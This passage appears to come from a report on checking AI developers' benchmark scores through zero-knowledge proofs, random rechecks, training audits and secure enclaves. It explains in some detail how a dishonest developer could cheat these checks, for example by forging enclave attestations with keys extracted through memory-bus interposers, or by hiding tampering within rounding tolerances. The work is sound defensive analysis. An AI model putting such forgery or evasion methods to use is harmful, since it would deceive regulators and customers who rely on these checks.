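Networks also contain non-linear functions, which additions and multiplications reproduce poorly. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Kang and colleagues calculated in advance its output for every possible input and put the pairs in a *lookup table*. The developer then proves that each input and output in the grid appear as a pair in the table.

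South and colleagues combine such pieces into more complicated functions, including one that finds the largest number in a list. A language model that always chooses the word with the highest score needs this function. Suppose the list is (3, 7, 5) and the developer claims a maximum of 7. The circuit subtracts one less than the claimed maximum, 6, from each number to get (−3, 1, −1), and ReLU turns this into (0, 1, 0). Every entry must be 0 or 1, and at least one must be 1. A false claim of 5 would fail because it gives (0, 3, 1), which contains a 3, and a false claim of 8 would fail because it gives only zeros.

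Converting a model to fixed-point numbers changes it slightly, and the proof covers the converted version. South and colleagues say that outputs can change by a few percent when the developer sacrifices accuracy to save resources. The developer can measure the effect on the score before generating the proof, which takes a lot of computation. A proven 74% is still the score of the fixed-point version, so a regulator should check separately how closely that version matches the one customers use.

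### An evaluation in four steps

In South and colleagues' protocol, software called ezkl first converts the developer's finished model into a circuit and generates two keys. The developer uses the proving key to make certificates, and anyone can use the verification key to check them. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, the proving key took up 219 gigabytes and the verification key 4.2 kilobytes.

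In the second step, the developer chooses a dataset, runs the model on it in the normal way, and saves each question and answer. Proving doesn't have to happen while the model runs, so the developer can collect all the answers first.

The third step is to prove each answer. The certificate contains the question, the answer and the hash of the weights, and it shows that weights with this hash produce this answer to this question. The circuit also calculates the hash, so the developer can't use one set of weights for the answers and another for the hash. Kang and colleagues calculate the hash in the circuit too, using Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits.

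A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires its own proof, which takes far longer to generate than the token did. If the 1,000 questions are multiple choice and the model answers with a single letter, the developer needs 1,000 proofs. If the answers are 200 tokens long, it needs 200,000. The developer can make the proofs in parallel because it already has the complete answers. The regulator has to check that the input in each proof includes the tokens from the earlier proofs for the same answer. Otherwise the developer could join pieces of different answers.

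The developer then has to turn the proofs of individual answers into evidence for a score. The simplest way is to publish all the proofs as a bundle. The regulator verifies each proof, checks that they all contain the same hash of the weights, and grades the answers with its own software. The regulator will notice if 98 of the 1,000 questions are missing. Others can also use the bundle to examine the results in ways the developer didn't intend. South and colleagues mention facial recognition systems, where good overall accuracy can hide much worse results for some groups of people.

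A developer that doesn't want to publish every answer can write another circuit that checks all the proofs, grades the answers and reveals only the score. The regulator then has to review the grading circuit as carefully as it would review a grader in an enclave. The list of questions, or a commitment to it, also has to be public. If the circuit accepted any 902 questions the developer selected, the developer could produce a valid proof of the inflated score of 82%.

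South and colleagues also provide a general aggregation circuit that combines the proofs but leaves the answers visible. They see little use for it in publishing a score, since it takes more computation than bundling the proofs and doesn't add privacy.

Some graders are hard to put in a circuit. For multiple-choice questions, the circuit only has to compare two letters, but HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, requires running the code that the model wrote. South and colleagues can prove that a model with a given hash wrote the code and let the regulator run that code. Proving the result without revealing the code would be much harder.

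### Connecting a later answer to the score

The fourth step comes after the developer has published the score and started serving customers. A customer who doubts that an answer came from the tested model can challenge the developer to prove it. The developer uses the same proving key and weights to show that the model with hash *c* gives the answer *y*\* to the customer's question *x*\*. If the tested model gives a different answer, the developer can't produce the proof and fails the challenge.

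Passing a challenge shows that the developer has a model with this hash that can give the answer, but not that this model originally gave it. The developer could have used a cheaper model that happened to give the same answer, then loaded the tested model afterwards to pass the challenge.

Random challenges make this harder to hide, because the cheaper model will sometimes answer differently. By Kang and colleagues' calculation, a customer who checks 72 random answers and finds no mismatch can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of all the answers are wrong. The check limits how often the answers differ from the tested model's, which is what most customers care about, but it can't rule out a substitute that differs very rarely, for example only on one dangerous topic.

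The customer also needs evidence of the original answer, since a dishonest developer could deny giving it. In Kang and colleagues' version, the customer deposits a hash of each question and answer with an escrow service, which also holds money from both sides. A developer that can't prove a challenged answer loses its deposit. Both schemes assume that the developer can reproduce the answer, which is difficult if the model chooses words at random or if the fixed-point version differs from the one that served the customer. South and colleagues allow answers to match within a margin of accuracy, but a wider margin makes it easier for the developer to substitute a similar model.

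Kang and colleagues also describe how a buyer can test a model on questions the developer hasn't seen. The two sides first exchange commitments to the model and the test set, so neither can change its file once the buyer sends the questions. The developer returns the model's answers with proofs, and the buyer calculates the accuracy.

Zero knowledge hides the developer's weights from the buyer, but the developer still sees the buyer's questions because it has to run the model on them. An enclave would be better for an evaluator that wants to reuse secret questions.

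### What replaces trust in the chip

According to Peng and colleagues, the security of an enclave depends on trust in the hardware maker and the platform, while the security of a proof depends on cryptographic assumptions. With a proof, a developer that opened its server and probed the memory could at most produce a wrong answer, and it would have no valid proof for that answer. The regulator has to trust only the computer it uses to check the proof.

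The cryptographic assumptions vary between proof systems. Kang and colleagues assume that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, and that a mathematical problem related to the one behind RSA encryption is hard to solve. Enclaves also rely on hashes, signatures and encryption, so a regulator that prefers proofs isn't taking on an entirely new kind of risk.

The circuit has to be right as well. Halo2's equations usually apply only to certain rows of the grid, and a selector *s* switches them on:

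*s* · (*a*·*b* − *c*) = 0.

If *s* is 1, *a* is 3 and *b* is 4, then *c* must be 12. If a programming error leaves *s* at 0, the equation holds for any *c*, and the developer could write 99 and still obtain a valid proof, but of the wrong statement. The regulator therefore needs to review the circuit and the software that generated it, and make sure that the verification key belongs to that circuit. In Kang and colleagues' system, the keys depend on the architecture and not on the weights, so a regulator that knows the architecture could generate the verification key itself. Doing so is like rebuilding an enclave's software to confirm its code measurement.

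Some proof systems also need a *trusted setup*. South and colleagues' version of Halo2 uses public parameters that somebody has to calculate from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, just as someone who extracts an attestation key can forge attestations. If the developer had run the setup alone, it could have kept the numbers, so its proof of 82% would not be evidence of the score.

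The usual remedy is a ceremony in which many people contribute randomness in turn and then delete their part. South and colleagues used parameters from a public ceremony called Perpetual Powers of Tau. The parameters are safe as long as at least one contributor deleted their secret, so a regulator that took part would have to trust only itself. Kang and colleagues used a form of Halo2 that avoids the secret.

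## What does it cost to prove or recheck a model's score?

Proving a language model's answer takes far less computing than it did in 2024, but still much more than producing the answer. A regulator that can tolerate a small chance of being fooled can avoid most of this computing by checking a random sample.

### From one token to 4,096

The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had only 250,000 parameters. Proving a single token of its output took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. The proof was 0.7 megabytes and took 2.7 seconds to check. Proving time depends on how many calculations a model performs, not directly on its number of parameters. An image decoder in the same trials had four times as many parameters but performed a quarter of the calculations, and it took 142 seconds to prove.

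Memory was the tighter limit because the proving key was 219 gigabytes. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that ezkl, the software South and colleagues used, ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine once a model's layers were wider than 512 numbers. NanoZK avoids this by proving the parts of each layer separately.

Later in 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, which has special methods for the matrix products and attention steps that make up most of a language model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof for Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

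One proof can cover a whole answer, because a single pass over the finished text gives the model's prediction at every position. The model needs a separate pass for each token only while it writes. *DiFR* (2025) gives 803 seconds for proving one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version but treats this as the time for one token, so its estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer is much too high. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) compares his own proof system with zkLLM per parameter and per token, and his ratios imply that the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens.

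Some systems run on ordinary processors. According to Solberg, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a CPU. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed another system, DeepProve, at 16-bit precision on 32 CPU threads. With a text of just 16 tokens, DeepProve took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small, 222 for GPT-2 Medium and 526 for GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters.

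Sable handles models of about 30 billion parameters on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. It rounds the inputs of each matrix product to 8-bit whole numbers. These are the costs per proof, where each proof covers a complete text, including the prompt:

| Model | Text in one proof | Proving time | GPU memory | Main memory | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
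| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 18.1 GiB | 72 GiB | 106 MiB | 20.2 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 36.8 GiB | 101 GiB | 135 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | 36.5 GiB | 83 GiB | 165 MiB | 26.5 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | four texts of 4,096 | 253.1 s | 63.5 GiB | 155 GiB | 239 MiB | 26.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 71.8 GiB | 175 GiB | 346 MiB | 40.2 s |

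For Qwen2.5-32B, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, and about 90 times as long as running the model in a faster standard engine. Proving four texts together took only 2.7 times as long as proving one, because the texts share the work on the weights. One long text takes longer to prove than four short ones because the attention calculations grow with the square of its length.

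Sable has two drawbacks for an evaluation. First, it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable for models with public weights. Second, it proves the score of the model's integer version rather than the original. For two Qwen3 models, the integer version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

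Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it proves a version of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights. The model has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. One H100 GPU processes 111 tokens per second, in windows of 1,024 tokens, and each proof is about 18.8 megabytes. By default, a proof confirms only the token that follows the window. An optional mode checks every token of an answer, but with a looser test than whether each token was the model's first choice.

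### The bill for 1,000 answers

A benchmark of 1,000 answers with 500 tokens each has 500,000 tokens to prove. At 4,096 tokens per proof, that makes 123 proofs. With Solberg's figure for Qwen2.5-32B, they would take

123 × 92.5 s ≈ 11,400 s ≈ 3.2 hours.

Renting the GPU would cost about $8 at the quoted price of $2.50 an hour. The regulator would receive 16 GiB of proofs and need 39 minutes to check them on one processor core.

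This estimate leaves out the questions and assumes that one proof can cover about eight answers without taking longer or costing more, which Solberg didn't test. If each answer had its own full-length proof, proving them all would take 1,000 × 92.5 seconds, or nearly 26 hours, and cost $64. The proofs would fill 132 GiB and take over five hours to check. The true cost is probably between the two estimates, since a proof of a shorter text should cost less. Either amount is small compared with the cost of the staff time that an audit requires.

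At the same rate, proving one agent task that uses a million tokens would take 6.3 hours, and Sable ran out of GPU memory on a text of 32,000 tokens.

The time FlashProve takes depends on the length of the answers. Checking 1,000 one-letter answers would take 1,000 windows at about nine seconds each, or 2.6 hours on one H100. If the answers were 500 tokens long, confirming every token in the default mode would take 500,000 windows, or about 53 days.

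### Rechecking 60 answers

Suppose the developer has falsified 50 of the 1,000 answers, which could raise its score by five percentage points. The regulator picks 60 answers at random and rechecks them, either by running the model itself or by asking for proofs. Each pick has a 95% chance of landing on an honest answer, so the chance of missing all 50 false ones is about

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

The exact figure is 4.2%, because the regulator doesn't pick the same answer twice. Even if each answer needed a full-length Sable proof, 60 proofs would take an hour and a half instead of 26 hours.

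The chance of catching a developer depends on how many answers it falsified. To raise its score from 74% to 82%, it would have to falsify 80 answers, and 60 checks would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. If it falsified only ten answers to gain one point, 60 checks would miss them all more than half the time, and the regulator would need about 260 checks to reduce that chance to 5%.

The regulator should also regrade all 1,000 recorded answers, which takes little compute. The sample tests only whether the model gave those answers, not whether the developer marked them correctly.

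The developer must commit to all its answers before the regulator draws the sample. Otherwise it could wait for the list of 60 questions, run the model honestly on those, invent the other 940 answers, and pass every time. A hash tree is a convenient way to commit. The developer hashes each answer with a random string, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and publishes that hash. It can later reveal any one answer, with about ten hashes that connect it to the published one.

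The regulator also has to supply the randomness for the draw. If the developer derived the sample by hashing its own commitment, as in the Fiat–Shamir transformation, it could retry until the sample missed every false answer. Each attempt would have a 4.6% chance of succeeding, so this would take about 22 attempts on average. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs of randomly chosen pieces of a model's computation and accounts for such retries. It takes 315 samples when the developer derives them from a hash and 153 when an outsider supplies the randomness, although the second figure also allows a higher error rate.

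The developer should not control the model's own randomness either. Many models choose each word partly at random, using a number called a seed. A developer who could choose the seed could rerun a hard question with different seeds until the model answered correctly, and every recheck with that seed would confirm the answer. To prevent this, Sable derives the seed from a nonce (a number used only once) that the client supplies.

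### Who needs the weights?

A regulator that reruns the model needs a copy of it, and developers of closed models rarely provide one. The methods that take less computation differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

| Method | Who needs the weights | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of all answers or a sample | Developer | A commitment to the weights |
| Rerunning a sample | Developer and regulator | The full prompts and any random seeds |
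| Rerunning a sample in an enclave | Developer, which loads them into the enclave | Trust in the enclave |
| Fingerprints of intermediate values | Usually developer and regulator | The full prompts and any random seeds |
| Refereed delegation | Two separate provers, and the referee for one step | At least one honest prover |

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, use an enclave only for the recheck, not for the whole run. Their system, AFTune, divides a model's layers into blocks. While the model runs on ordinary GPUs, the developer saves the values that pass from each block to the next and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer later chooses a block, and an enclave on the developer's side loads that block's weights and input, reruns it, and compares the result with the saved output. Each block's output is also the next block's input, so the developer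 can't alter one saved value without creating a mismatch in a neighbouring block.

The enclave can be much smaller than the model because it holds only one block at a time. The researchers used CPU enclaves with 16 gigabytes of memory to check Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Saving and hashing the values made a request 4% to 15% slower and took up 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes. Each recheck took 6 to 27 seconds.

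A system called TOPLOC attaches a *fingerprint*, a compact summary of the values inside the model, to each answer. A regulator with the same weights can run the model over the finished answer and check whether the fingerprint roughly matches. This can expose a substituted model even if its answers look plausible. But Song notes that an outside customer of a closed model can't make the comparison, because it has neither the weights nor the hidden parts of the prompt.

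*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a variant for a customer who has only a commitment to the weights. The developer commits to every value in the network with a hash tree, then reveals the values and weights along one path through it. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking 12 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to generate a zkLLM proof. The method is fast because it checks only one path, so a developer that tampered elsewhere in the network would pass. Each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and reveals a few of the weights.

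*Refereed delegation* uses two provers that run the same computation separately. The referee accepts the result if they agree, and otherwise looks for the first step where they differ. For example, a 500-token answer from a model with 64 layers has 32,000 steps, counting each layer once per token. The referee asks both provers for a hash of their values after step 16,000. If the hashes match, the first difference comes after that step, and otherwise it comes at or before it. Each question halves the range, so 15 are enough to find the step. The referee then takes the last values both provers agreed on, runs that one step with the committed weights, and sees which prover was wrong.

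No one has to generate a proof, but the model has to run twice, and the two provers must not collude. Two servers belonging to the developer would agree on the same false score. For a closed model, the second prover would have to be an outside organisation that the developer trusts with its weights, and that organisation could run the benchmark itself instead.

### Why two honest runs can differ

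Scores are harder to recheck because a model running on GPUs often gives different outputs for the same input. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.00, because 1.004 rounds down to 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds up to 1.01.

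A GPU splits long sums among many processing units and combines the parts. How it does this depends on the software and on how many requests it is processing together. A server that groups the developer's question with 30 others may add the numbers in a different order from a regulator's machine that runs the question alone. The totals can then differ slightly. If two words have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later word can then differ too.

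A regulator that compares only the final texts would accuse honest developers of cheating. It is better to run the model over the text the developer recorded, so that one changed word doesn't affect the rest, and to allow small differences in the numbers. Refereed delegation can't allow these differences if it compares hashes, because even the smallest one changes a hash completely. The referee would then have to blame one of two honest provers. To avoid this, the provers need software that always adds in the same order, or whole-number arithmetic like Sable's, which gives the same total in any order.

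### Cheating within the tolerance

Any tolerance for differences between honest runs also gives a dishonest developer some room to tamper. To measure how much, Jin, Zhang and colleagues searched for the smallest changes to a model's internal values that would alter its prediction, and compared them with the differences between honest runs. With bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the two ranges often overlapped, so no threshold could reliably separate tampering from rounding. With 32-bit numbers, the honest differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below even the smallest successful change. The researchers therefore recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking a model's answers.

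They add that a provider would struggle to exploit the 16-bit tolerance because it would have to find the right change while a customer waited for an answer. A developer that runs a public benchmark on its own server doesn't face that time limit. It knows the reference answers and can spend days looking for changes that turn wrong answer letters into right ones before it commits to anything. A regulator should require the higher precision for an evaluation, even if the developer serves its customers at 16 bits.

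FlashProve-Next checks 16-bit and smaller number formats as they are, but it tolerates much larger deviations. At its default limit of 50%, a developer could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer, and still pass. Song chose this limit to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, which alters nearly every step. But in a multiple-choice test, changing one token can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and a single changed letter in a long answer would still fall below the limit.

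### Checking the training as well

A proof or recheck of the score would not show whether the developer had trained the model on the test questions. To rule that out, a regulator needs evidence about the training, which takes far more computation than the evaluation.

AFTune can audit fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model. Recording the blocks made fine-tuning the two language models 11% to 36% slower. For Llama-3.1-8B, a customer that checks 5% of the blocks has a calculated 87% chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the training steps. Brief tampering is much harder to find. If the provider altered 10% of the parameters in a single step, checking half of the blocks would catch the change only about half the time.

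*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records training from the start. After each update of the weights, the system stores a fingerprint of the new weights and hashes of the data and the optimiser's state (the running averages that guide later updates). It then replays a random sample of the updates to check whether the declared data and procedure lead to the recorded result. If the record is sound, a regulator that has the training data can search that data for the test questions.

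In trials with models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system performed best when training was split across GPUs, because it could copy data while the GPUs communicated with each other. In one such run with a 2-billion-parameter model, replaying 1% of the updates made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. By comparison, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for cryptographic proofs of training, covered a single text of 512 tokens in 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion.

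Liu and Sharma detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time, at the amounts that earlier research had found were enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model. But they spread the changes evenly over the training. If a developer put all the test questions into one update, replaying 1% of updates would give only a 1% chance of including that one. Seeing the questions once would probably raise the model's score less than seeing them repeatedly, but it might still help.

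The more serious weakness for a distrustful regulator is that, in Liu and Sharma's fast version, the checking program runs on the trainer's own machine. They assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or alter the program because its code is deliberately hard to understand, but a trainer with full control of the machine and a strong motive might be able to. Their formal security argument relies instead on a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, and using such a proof would be slower.

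## Can the machine's owner forge an attestation?

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that a person who can open a server can steal secrets from its enclaves, including keys that let them forge attestations. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Every enclave evaluation described so far, including AFTune's rechecks, relies on the developer being unable to do this.

### A product for cloud customers

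Chip makers designed server enclaves mainly for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider. Gloria Z attributes the demand to the privileged software that a provider runs on every machine, which could otherwise read customers' data. The enclave protects against that software, and the provider relies on guards and locked doors to prevent hardware tampering.

When an evaluation runs on the scored party's server, the developer operates the machine. It can open the case whenever it likes, practise on a second server with the same processor, and spend months on an attack. An intruder in a cloud data centre would have to get past the guards and finish before anyone noticed.

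Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* that server enclaves rely on the operator for physical security, even though many applications use them so that nobody has to trust the operator.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

All three attacks from 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted data that passes through, while Battering RAM also redirects it.

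| Attack | Enclaves attacked | Memory type | Equipment | Reported time | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | under $1,000 | under 45 minutes | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | under €50 | not given | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | under $1,000 | 3 or 15 minutes | Intel's key for certifying attestation keys, and a program's signing key on AMD |

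Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. They could build the interposer from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports how long it takes to extract the key.

KU Leuven, which developed the Battering RAM attack with the University of Birmingham, says that it works on both Intel and AMD servers and leaves no trace, and that an attacker could get the necessary access through a data centre's maintenance staff. Intel describes the result on SGX as arbitrary read and write access to protected memory. A developer with that memory access could run the approved harness, change the count of correct answers from 740 to 820, and let the enclave sign the result, without needing to forge an attestation.

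The processor's own access checks don't prevent this, because the interposer acts after the processor has approved a request and sent it to memory.

TEE.fail, by the group behind WireTap, extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory and therefore to current confidential virtual machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a three-minute attack and notes that the attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an Ethereum Research forum post by someone who works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain network on enclaves, gives about 15 minutes. The difference would matter to an intruder, but hardly to a developer that is working in its own server room and already controls the kernel.

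The price also matters less than the headlines suggested, because a large AI developer could easily have afforded even the earlier estimate of $170,000 that Chuang and colleagues mention for such a set-up. The finding that hobbyists could do the work with simple tools matters more for evaluations, because it means a dishonest developer would need few specialists or accomplices.

### Why repeated ciphertext gives secrets away

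The three attacks exploit the fact that server processors encrypt memory deterministically, meaning that if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same. The encryption combines the data with a secret key and the memory address. On AMD's chips, for instance, the same data has different ciphertexts at different addresses.

Suppose the harness records whether each answer was right or wrong at one fixed address, and the first three ciphertexts are 9f2c, 41d0 and 9f2c. An observer can see that the first and third answers got the same verdict without decrypting anything. If the observer knows from another source that the first answer was right, they can infer that the third was right and the second wrong.

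A signing key can leak in the same way. While computing a signature, the processor reads a series of values from memory that depend on a secret number. Someone who recognises repeated values can gradually work out that number and then the key. Chuang and colleagues obtained an Intel key after observing only one signature.

Programmers' defences against some leaks of this kind did not stop TEE.fail. On AMD's newest chips, the researchers extracted a key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though its code takes the same time whatever the key is. They had also switched on ciphertext hiding, a feature that prevents the hypervisor from reading an enclave's encrypted memory. The attestation report shows whether the feature is active, so a regulator can insist on it. It helps against a dishonest administrator who works through software, but not against an interposer, which reads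 the ciphertext directly from the memory bus.

A processor could avoid the leak by mixing a value that changes with every write into the encryption. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did this, and also detected altered or replayed memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, the server version lost these protections when Intel raised the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The larger memory helps an evaluator fit a large model into an enclave, but the change that provided it also made the attacks possible.

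### A forged report that passes every check

Chuang and colleagues extracted the platform-specific key, which certifies an Intel chip's attestation key, from a machine that Intel's verification rated as fully up to date. They could then create their own attestation keys and certify them as genuine.

In the earlier example, the regulator expected the nonce b482, firmware version 9 or later and the code measurement 7c1e. A developer with the stolen key could write all three into a report and sign it. It could also include the hash of a key it generated on an ordinary computer, then use that key to sign a score of 82%. Rebuilding the harness from source wouldn't expose the forgery, because the correct measurement is public and the developer can copy it. According to the Ethereum Research post, a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements still passed verification at Intel's highest trust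 level.

A forger doesn't need to run anything on the machine that supplied the key. A developer could buy one server, extract its key, and use it to forge reports for an evaluation that supposedly took place elsewhere.

AMD's attestation key is harder to reach this way because AMD's security processor signs the reports. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that on SGX and TDX the attestation key is in main memory, where an interposer can observe it. But the harness signs the score with its own private key, which it keeps in protected memory, and Chuang and colleagues extracted a key of this kind from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine. A developer could let the approved enclave start, obtain a genuine attestation of its public key, and then sign a different score with the stolen private key.

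Because trust in the GPU's report depends on the CPU enclave, a forged CPU report makes the GPU's report worthless too. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with two applications, one of them a front end for a language model. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran the workloads without protection. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, the researchers said they could supply "incorrect output, while still faking a successfully completed attestation process."

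When the researchers published TEE.fail, The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory. That is weak reassurance about forged evaluations, because a forgery would leave nothing visible except a valid report.

### Out of scope for Intel and AMD

Intel and AMD don't dispute the findings. Intel says, as it did in 2021, that its memory encryption isn't meant to prevent such attacks, and it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It says the encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against a physical attacker. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel takes the same position on DDR5. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise announces no plans for a fix.

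This position is defensible for a product that runs in guarded data centres. But it means a regulator who accepts an attestation from a developer's own server room relies on a property neither company promises.

Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have a mode that protects memory integrity cryptographically. This makes redirection attacks such as Battering RAM harder, but it doesn't hide repeated ciphertext from an observer. Chuang and colleagues ran TEE.fail on fifth-generation Xeons, and report that Intel considers it impossible to change the encryption engine with an update.

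New hardware had not solved the problem by September 2026. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust fix. The consumer version of SGX used encryption that changed with every write, but Sakurai notes that Intel has discontinued it, partly because of its performance. TEE.fail suggests that programs could add their own protection against repeated values, but that this would probably add a lot of overhead. Since 2025, chip owners have gained new ways to prove which machines they control.

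### Flaws that an update can fix

Many weaknesses in enclaves are ordinary software errors. A review of TDX 1.5 by Intel and Microsoft examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them broke TDX's basic security guarantee by letting an attacker forge attestation data or take control of the whole TDX Module. Google's later review, described above, found five more flaws.

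Intel can correct such errors with an update, and a regulator can require the corrected version. Each update also changes the attestation keys, so a key stolen through the old flaw can't sign for the new version. The remaining danger is that someone exploits a flaw before anyone reports it.

An update doesn't have the same effect on a physical attack, because the owner can install the newest firmware and extract the new key with the same equipment.

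*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a case between the two, a software-only attack on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. AMD's protection against old firmware fails if someone obtains the root seed, the secret number from which the chip derives the signing key for every firmware version. Shen and Qin got the security processor to run their own code under outdated firmware, then extracted the seed. They could then forge reports for any version, so a regulator would gain no protection by requiring version 9.

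The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware. A server's owner has both without opening the case. The seed is part of the hardware, so newer firmware doesn't replace it. Shen and Qin claim the result only for Milan chips. A cautious regulator would refuse attestations from those chips, at least when the scored party administers them.

### Revoking a stolen key

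If a chip maker learns that someone has extracted a key, it can revoke the key's certificate. The TEE.fail researchers set up an automated service that issued fake attestations signed with a genuine key. In November 2025, Intel added the key to its revocation list and told verifiers to download the new list. Verifiers with an older copy would still accept the forgeries, as did the sample checking tool that came with the researchers' service, which had an old copy.

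Revocation works when a stolen key becomes public. A developer that extracted a key from its own server would keep it secret and use it only for its own reports, so Intel would have no reason to investigate.

Discovering late that a key was extracted also casts doubt on earlier results. If Intel revokes a chip's certificate in November, the regulator has to decide what to do about a score signed with that chip's key in April. The nonce proves that the report was signed in April, but the report doesn't show whether the developer already had the key.

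### Proving where a chip is

Since the attacks require access to the hardware, a regulator could accept attestations only from machines in guarded buildings. Large cloud providers have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. The Ethereum Research post argues that an attack there would be hard to hide, because several people would have to get the equipment in, install it on a running server and retrieve the data.

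A standard attestation identifies the chip and its software but not the building that houses them. According to the post, its author could take the firmware that Google publishes for its TDX machines, run it in a basement, and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. A developer could therefore claim to have rented a guarded machine while running the evaluation on one of its own.

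Some cloud services close this gap by signing a statement themselves. AWS signs the attestations from its Nitro Enclaves, and Microsoft's Azure signs the keys of its virtual machines. Google's Confidential Space, which Trask and colleagues used for Gemini, issues a token signed by Google. According to the post, Google's ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines had no such statement, and neither did smaller hosts such as OVH.

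Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let any operator provide one for Intel chips:

1. The operator reads each chip's unique identifier from a certificate that Intel has signed.
2. It signs an endorsement that contains the identifier and gives it to verifiers.
3. The regulator checks the attestation in the usual way, then compares the identifier in Intel's certificate with the one in the endorsement.

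A developer that extracted a key from its own chip could forge the rest of the report. But Intel's certificate ties the key to that chip, which the data centre has never endorsed, so the comparison fails.

Sources disagree about whether operators can use this yet. The Ethereum Research post says Intel had published the specification but not the tools. Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that Intel ships the endorsement as part of DCAP, its software for checking attestations, so the post may be out of date. The scheme doesn't cover AMD's chips. AMD has long offered cloud providers a signing key that identifies the provider, but Sakurai doubts that other organisations can get one.

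Sakurai's own system, TEE Anchor, uses the same idea for Intel, AMD and Arm enclaves. The organisation issues ordinary certificates for its chips and can withdraw one as soon as it suspects a problem, without waiting for the chip maker. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. Sakurai works for Acompany, a confidential computing company, and TEE Anchor is still a prototype.

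Other proposals rely less on the operator's word. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) links a confidential virtual machine to a separate security chip, or its virtual equivalent, that the cloud provider vouches for. This gives attackers another component to target, and by Sakurai's account the process takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. An alliance with the same name sends people to confirm that a particular provider controls particular machines. Inspecting a network of thousands of servers this way would be slow, but an evaluation may need only one server.

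An endorsement is only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs it. TEE Anchor's security analysis assumes that attackers can't reach the endorsed machines, and makes the organisation responsible for ensuring this. If the scored party endorses the chips in its own server room, the regulator learns only that the chips belong to the party with the motive to attack them.

A developer could also extract the key from its own server before sending the server to a respected data centre. After the data centre locks the server in a cage and endorses it, the developer could still use the key to forge reports that carry the endorsed identifier. The data centre should therefore buy the hardware itself or reset it on arrival. Resetting an SGX platform gives it a new identifier, so forgeries made with the old key no longer match. When the data centre sells the server, it must withdraw its endorsement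 so that the buyer can't use it.

### Three enclaves, one answer

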